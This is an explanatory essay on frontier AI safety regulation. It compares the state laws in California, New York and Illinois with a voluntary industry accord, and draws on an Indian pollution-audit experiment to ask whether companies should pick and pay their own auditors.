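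In an early dispute, in February 2026, the watchdog Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as reaching its "High" level for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, and that it had complied. A year earlier, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation rather than its legal obligations.

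The dispute also shows how a company can protect itself. Because California's law sets no minimum level of safety, the company can rewrite an ambiguous passage to require less, publish the change with a reason, and comply with the weaker version.

Neither California's nor New York's law includes the Seoul condition for holding back a model. California's law requires a company to describe its thresholds and follow its framework, but does not itself require anyone to hold a model back. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, rewritten to resemble California's law, dropped the ban.

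Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that the other two states left out of their laws. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The White House Accord also calls for its signatories to use an outside auditor, but they can later choose to stop.

The state laws also apply to some companies that never made the promise. Alibaba did not sign in Seoul but easily exceeds the revenue limit, so California's main duties would apply to it if it trained a model above the computing limit and offered it in the state. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company might be difficult. Smaller developers such as Moonshot may fall below the revenue limit however capable their models are.

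The fines are small for the companies that these laws do cover. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Even the $3 million that New York can seek for repeated violations is very little for such a company. The laws probably depend more on publicity, whistleblowers and the wish to avoid an official finding of dishonesty, especially at companies preparing to go public.

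### Do the rules protect the companies that write them?

People distrust rules written by market leaders partly because smaller companies may struggle to afford compliance. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company with $50 billion, but 25% at one with $20 million. If hospitals and banks then bought only from audited developers, a small company that couldn't afford the audit might have to close, even if its models were safe.

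The danger is greater under private standards than under the new laws. California and New York exempt smaller developers from the most expensive duties. The accord does not distinguish between companies by size, and three very large companies are designing the Standards Authority. Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Giving small developers, customers and independent researchers seats on the board would make the authority easier to trust, as would charging companies according to their revenue.

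If small companies are exempt, the rules won't cover a developer that has few customers but releases an open-weight model that can help people attack a power grid. A limit based on what a model can do would cover such a developer, but someone would have to test the model before deciding whether the rules applied.

### Companies choosing their own referee

There is unusually good evidence on whether a company should pick and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required these plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

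For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

Measuring whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor's work would be harder to repeat. But the incentives are similar, and all three changes are possible for AI. Anthropic already says funding should eventually come from a pool. The signatories could start one at their next meeting, without waiting for Congress, and let someone else assign the auditors. Agreeing to be checked by an auditor they had not chosen would show they were serious.

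### Whether promises delay the law

The charge that companies use promises to put off legislation is harder to prove, because legislators have many reasons for acting slowly. The best evidence comes from California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire independent auditors every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September, four months after the Seoul summit. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. There is little sign that the Seoul promises persuaded him. Still, no state will now require such audits before 2028.

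In August 2025, OpenAI came closer to using a promise in place of a law. It wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The argument for this is sensible, since a company gains nothing from writing the same report three times. But an agreement with a federal agency could be much weaker than the state's rules, and the company would be helping to write it.

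The federal government could make the problem worse. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the courts struck down the state laws or Congress overrode them, and only the accord remained, voluntary promises would replace legal duties in the United States. The companies could show they don't want this by opposing any federal law that removes state duties without replacing them with equally strong federal ones.

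Defenders can reasonably reply that voluntary promises can take effect faster than laws. Companies signed the accord in September 2026 and are due to have auditors three months later, at least a year before Illinois requires them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. An industry body could revise its tests every few months as models improve.

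The reply on expertise is also partly right. Companies know their own models best, and a legislator writing rules in 2024 would probably not have thought to require a company to prevent attacks on outsiders during its own tests. But the companies did not think of it in time either. Much of their advantage comes from access to information, which embedded evaluators and regulators could also be given.

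The third reply is that promises serve as drafts for later law, and the history of safety frameworks supports it. Companies tried out the frameworks, then made them a shared promise at a summit, and legislators then had a working example to copy. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In November, Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would require auditing, embedded evaluators and risk assessments.

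But a draft can also limit what a later law requires. Legislators found it easier to require the documents that companies already published than to require a company to hold back a dangerous model. If they treat the accord the same way, a future law may require every developer to have an auditor but let the developer choose the auditor and keep the report private.
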